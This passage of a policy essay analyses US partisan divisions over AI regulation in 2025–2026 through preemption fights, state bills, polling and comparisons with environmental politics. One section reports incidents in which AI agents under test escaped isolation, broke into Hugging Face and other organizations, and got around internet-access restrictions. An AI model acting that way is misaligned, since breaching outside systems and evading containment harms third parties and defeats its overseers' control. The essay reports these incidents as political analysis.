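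The Senate vote makes the parties look more united than they were. Cruz had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. After Blackburn abandoned the deal, the moratorium probably had no chance, so its supporters had little to gain by voting for it. Axios (2025) reported that its Republican opponents valued their own states' AI rules and objected that the moratorium put popular internet grants at risk. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. These reasons have little to do with catastrophic risk. As with the Byrd-Hagel resolution, senators agreed to reject one set of terms, which is weak evidence of what they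 would accept.

Republican leaders tried again that December to put preemption in the annual defense bill, but Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Donald Trump then bypassed Congress with an executive order on December 11. The order both created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it. A later president could cancel the order, as Trump canceled Joe Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

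Views on federal preemption of state AI laws are a poor measure of views on AI risk. Someone who wants strong federal audits may accept preemption to get them, while a conservative who dislikes federal power may oppose both. The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 combined audits with three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Soon afterward, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would block new state rules for AI developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

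The parties still agree easily on milder measures. In 2026 the House Science Committee approved two AI bills 29–0, one of which asks a federal agency to write voluntary guidelines for preparing government data. These votes show that AI does not automatically divide the parties, though the data bill would have cost AI companies nothing.

### Divisions inside each party

Democrats hold large majorities in the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois, so those states could pass laws on frontier AI without Republican votes. But nearly all Republicans in New York's Senate voted for the RAISE Act, which passed 58–1. They may have found it easy to support a bill that was going to pass anyway.

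Utah is a better test because Republicans control its government. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days, and would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

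Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. John McCain moved to the right on climate when he faced a primary challenge. Fiefia's win suggests that Republican primary voters don't yet treat AI regulation as a test of loyalty, though many other things can decide a single state primary. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back. He argues that states should handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

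Democrats disagree among themselves too. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law that dropped many of its safety and testing requirements, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom the industry's political committee supported, says a federal law should preserve "American innovation and competitiveness".

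On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", said the companies had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

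Trump's accord may make it safer for Republicans to support outside audits, since he has now endorsed a form of them. It also lets Republicans argue that no law is necessary. George H. W. Bush followed his promise to cut acid rain by sending Congress a bill, which Republicans had to vote on. Trump's accord required nothing from Congress, so it doesn't indicate how Republicans would vote on an AI bill.

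### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new House will include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each led the writing of a state AI law.

The new balance of power closely resembles that of 1990, when George Mitchell led 55 Democrats in the Senate and George H. W. Bush, a Republican, was president. If all 56 Democrats support an AI bill, they will need four Republicans to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Democrats therefore have a strong reason to look for Republican partners, a reason they lacked in the House in 2009. But Bush wanted a clean air law, while Trump has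 opposed slowing AI down.

Early signs since the election are mixed. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety, and one of its three leaders is a Texas Republican. Both parties' House leaders also support tighter limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. But Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would stay in force and developers would have to disclose more when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. If she does, the leading House bill on frontier AI will lose its Republican co-author, much as climate policy lost its Republican sponsors.

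The election also gave Democrats a reason to treat AI as their own issue. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania campaigned on unease about data centers or the AI industry. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology executives of building bunkers while warning of human extinction. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes Ossoff as a possible presidential candidate in 2028. Merkley and Stecula's study of climate news found that Republican skepticism rose after prominent Democrats spoke about climate change. If opinion on AI follows the same pattern, a Democratic presidential candidate who made extinction a main theme could make Republicans more skeptical of the risk, even if his warning was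 correct.

It is hard to say how much AI affected the result. More than half of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, but people often say an issue matters when pollsters ask about it directly. Of the 48 congressional candidates the industry's committee supported, 41 won, though many ran in safe seats. Some of the committee's candidates also may not support its agenda. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race, and he later supported state AI rules.

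### How Republicans and Democrats switched places

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The table shows the percentage who said they were more concerned, as reported in Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean toward it.

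| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 points |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 points |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 points |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 points |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 point |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 points |

The latest survey covered 3,488 adults, interviewed between June 22 and 28, 2026 (SSRS, 2026). The national share concerned about AI was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, but Republican concern fell by ten points while Democratic concern rose by ten. In 2024 Republicans were 12 points more likely than Democrats to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but by 2026 Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to expect this.

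After 2023, concern about AI rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, the two groups that are also furthest apart on climate. It hardly changed among moderates in either party.

A 7-point gap is small, but the gap on whether global warming had begun was only 4 points in 1997 and had reached 12 by 2001. The questions are too different to show that AI is at the stage climate change had reached in 1999, but the climate figures suggest that large gaps can start out about this size. The reversal also counts against the idea that conservative values determine what Republicans think of AI, since those values did not reverse between 2023 and 2026.

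Cues from party leaders are a plausible cause of the shift. Democrats became more concerned than Republicans between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, when Trump returned to office and backed the AI industry. But Republican concern had already fallen by four points in 2024, while Biden was president. Democrats may have been reacting to news about layoffs and data centers rather than to their leaders.

Trust in government has followed the presidency more clearly. The Pew Research Center reported that in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, a larger share than among Democrats. Democrats used to be the more trusting party, according to Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Many people seem to answer the question based on who is in charge. A Democrat can therefore want strict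 rules but doubt that the Trump administration will enforce them.

An experiment could separate the influence of leaders from other causes. Researchers could describe the same audit rule to everyone, tell some that Trump proposed it and others that a Democrat did, and compare support for it. Polls taken a year apart can't do this because too much else changes in between.

### Worry about AI and support for rules

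Other polls from 2026 show that the gap depends heavily on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, respondents said which consequences of AI they considered a high risk. A Fox News poll in May covered the goals of regulation (Fox News, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 2026). A June poll by the AI Policy Institute covered a specific rule (Miami Herald, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*).

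| Opinion | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public interest should be the priority | Fox News | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | Miami Herald | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI | The Pulse of NH | 68% | 55% | 13 points |
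| AI is bad for society | The Pulse of NH | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
| High risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| The United States should coordinate with other countries | Fox News | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 points |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| High risk of more economic inequality | The Pulse of NH | 66% | 36% | 30 points |

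The widest gaps are on matters that already divided the parties, such as inequality and working with other countries. The same may be true of the question about speed. During the survey in late September, the heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown and Trump was rejecting one, so some people may have answered that question based on their view of him.

Only 24 percent of Republicans see a high risk of human extinction from AI, but 64 percent would have the government review advanced models before release. Supporters of a review rule can therefore win over Republicans without first convincing them that AI might cause human extinction. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, also consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People who agree on that goal may still disagree about the means, which could range from an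 audit to a pause.

People can also support a policy in a poll without having to accept its drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute wants tighter regulation, and its poll question, as quoted in the newspaper, doesn't mention cost, delay or competition with China. Most Republicans also support taking part in international efforts on climate change, but few Republicans in Congress vote for climate bills.

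Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. More people answered "about the same" on AI regulation than on any other issue, including 22 percent of both Democrats and Republicans. These voters have no strong party position to defend, so leaders could still move them in either direction.

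### What the 2026 incidents made visible

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents got around restrictions on their internet access.

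These incidents fit "easy to picture" best of the four meanings of visible harm. A program that escapes from a test and attacks strangers is a familiar story. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) immediately thought of the film *Terminator*. Ungar would call this a bridging metaphor, like the hole in the shield. The incidents have also already happened, and investigators could trace each one to a named company.

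However, nobody could see the harm directly. Investigators had to reconstruct the attacks from computer records, much as scientists discovered the ozone hole with instruments. The incidents also injured nobody, as far as is known. Like the ozone hole, they matter mainly as a warning of something worse, and people can dispute what that is.

After an incident, one engineer may conclude that advanced agents are hard to control and want limits on them, while another may blame a careless test setup and want a better test. In the October poll, 73 percent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Only 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction, a less familiar danger. People may therefore see the incidents as a reason for better cybersecurity rather than as evidence that humans could lose control of AI.

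Existing surveys can't show how much the incidents changed opinion. Pew's survey ended two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and AP-NORC's began about ten weeks after it, but they asked different questions. The July attack cannot have caused the reversal, though, because Democrats were already the more worried party in June.

Even if the incidents raised concern, they may not have narrowed the partisan gap, just as disasters rarely narrowed it on climate. Trump has called AI warnings a hoax, which gives Republicans a reason to discount an incident. But more than half of Republicans already think AI is developing too fast, so he has not persuaded most of his party.

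### Jobs and data centers

Most Americans encounter AI through work, chatbots or data center construction, not through a hacking incident. The truck driver who mentioned *Terminator* said he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the AP-NORC survey, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

These concerns could help pass a safety law by making voters generally suspicious of AI companies. They could also keep Congress from passing one, since its time is limited and a law on layoffs would do nothing about a dangerous model. Help for displaced workers has also long divided the parties, as in the 1990 vote on aid to coal miners. An AI bill that combined audits with generous unemployment benefits might lose Republicans who would have voted for the audits alone.

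Data centers are the most visible part of the AI industry, and few other AI issues unite local voters as much. Large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Opposition was high in cities, suburbs and rural areas. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data center construction.

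But people object to data centers largely because of their effects on the environment and local resources, which would be much the same if the AI models were perfectly safe. Blocking a data center in one town may only move it to another. The issue could also lead people to see AI as an environmental issue, and the parties differ more on the environment than on almost anything else. In the AP-NORC survey, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to say that the government should make limiting AI's environmental harm a priority. Republican voters who oppose a nearby data center might still reject a bill that their leaders call environmental regulation.

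CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose data centers. They may oppose data centers because they fear AI, or they may have come to distrust AI after a dispute over a data center near them. If the dispute came first, their distrust might fade once the data center is built somewhere else.

### Whether partisanship helped environmentalists

In AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, Jeffrey Heninger concludes that partisanship did not help environmentalists. This matters for AI because some advocates might welcome a partisan fight, since conflict attracts attention and one party would adopt their cause.

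Heninger first looked at public opinion. In 1990, more than 70 percent of each party wanted more government spending on the environment. Republican support later fell, which lowered overall support. On four Gallup questions about global warming, overall opinion was roughly flat from 2001 to 2021. To measure attention, Heninger counted how often books used certain phrases. "Acid rain", "ozone" and "deforestation" all peaked in the early 1990s, around the time the environment became a partisan issue. "Climate change" leveled off after 1990 and did not start rising again until the mid-2000s.

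He then counted major environmental laws and amendments in each presidential term since 1945. Congress passed far more of them from the 1960s through the 1980s than afterward. The Senate approved four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, but it never approved four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents increasingly acted without Congress, and their successors reversed their actions. Barack Obama's administration negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Trump withdrew from it, and Biden rejoined it.

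The opinion data are the strongest part of this argument because they show the decline within one party, while the count of laws is weaker evidence. Congress may have passed fewer environmental laws after 1990 partly because it had already passed the most important ones. Growing conflict between the parties also made other legislation harder to pass, so Heninger can't attribute the whole decline in environmental laws to environmentalism becoming partisan. Counting laws also ignores their size. The Inflation Reduction Act, which Democrats passed alone, spent more on climate than any earlier federal law.

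Its later history supports Heninger, however. Republicans cut the act back within three years, whereas the acid rain cap has lasted more than 35.

When bipartisan cooperation on the environment ended, environmentalists could still rely on two decades of bipartisan laws, which even hostile presidents had to work within. Supporters of AI safety have no comparable federal statute. If AI becomes fully partisan before Congress passes one, they would start from a worse position than environmentalists did in the 1990s.

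On the other hand, a few states may be able to regulate AI without Republican help. California is home to several of the leading developers, and a developer that writes a safety plan for one large state can use it everywhere. Democrats in such states could accomplish more on AI than they could on CO2, which comes from power plants and cars across the country. They would lose that advantage if Congress overrode state laws, a step that some Republicans have joined Democrats in opposing.

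Speed is the best argument for accepting a partisan fight. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, a strong law that one party passes quickly might do more good, even if the other party later repeals it, than a weak compromise that takes a decade. But Democrats can't pass such a law alone before 2029, since Trump could veto it.
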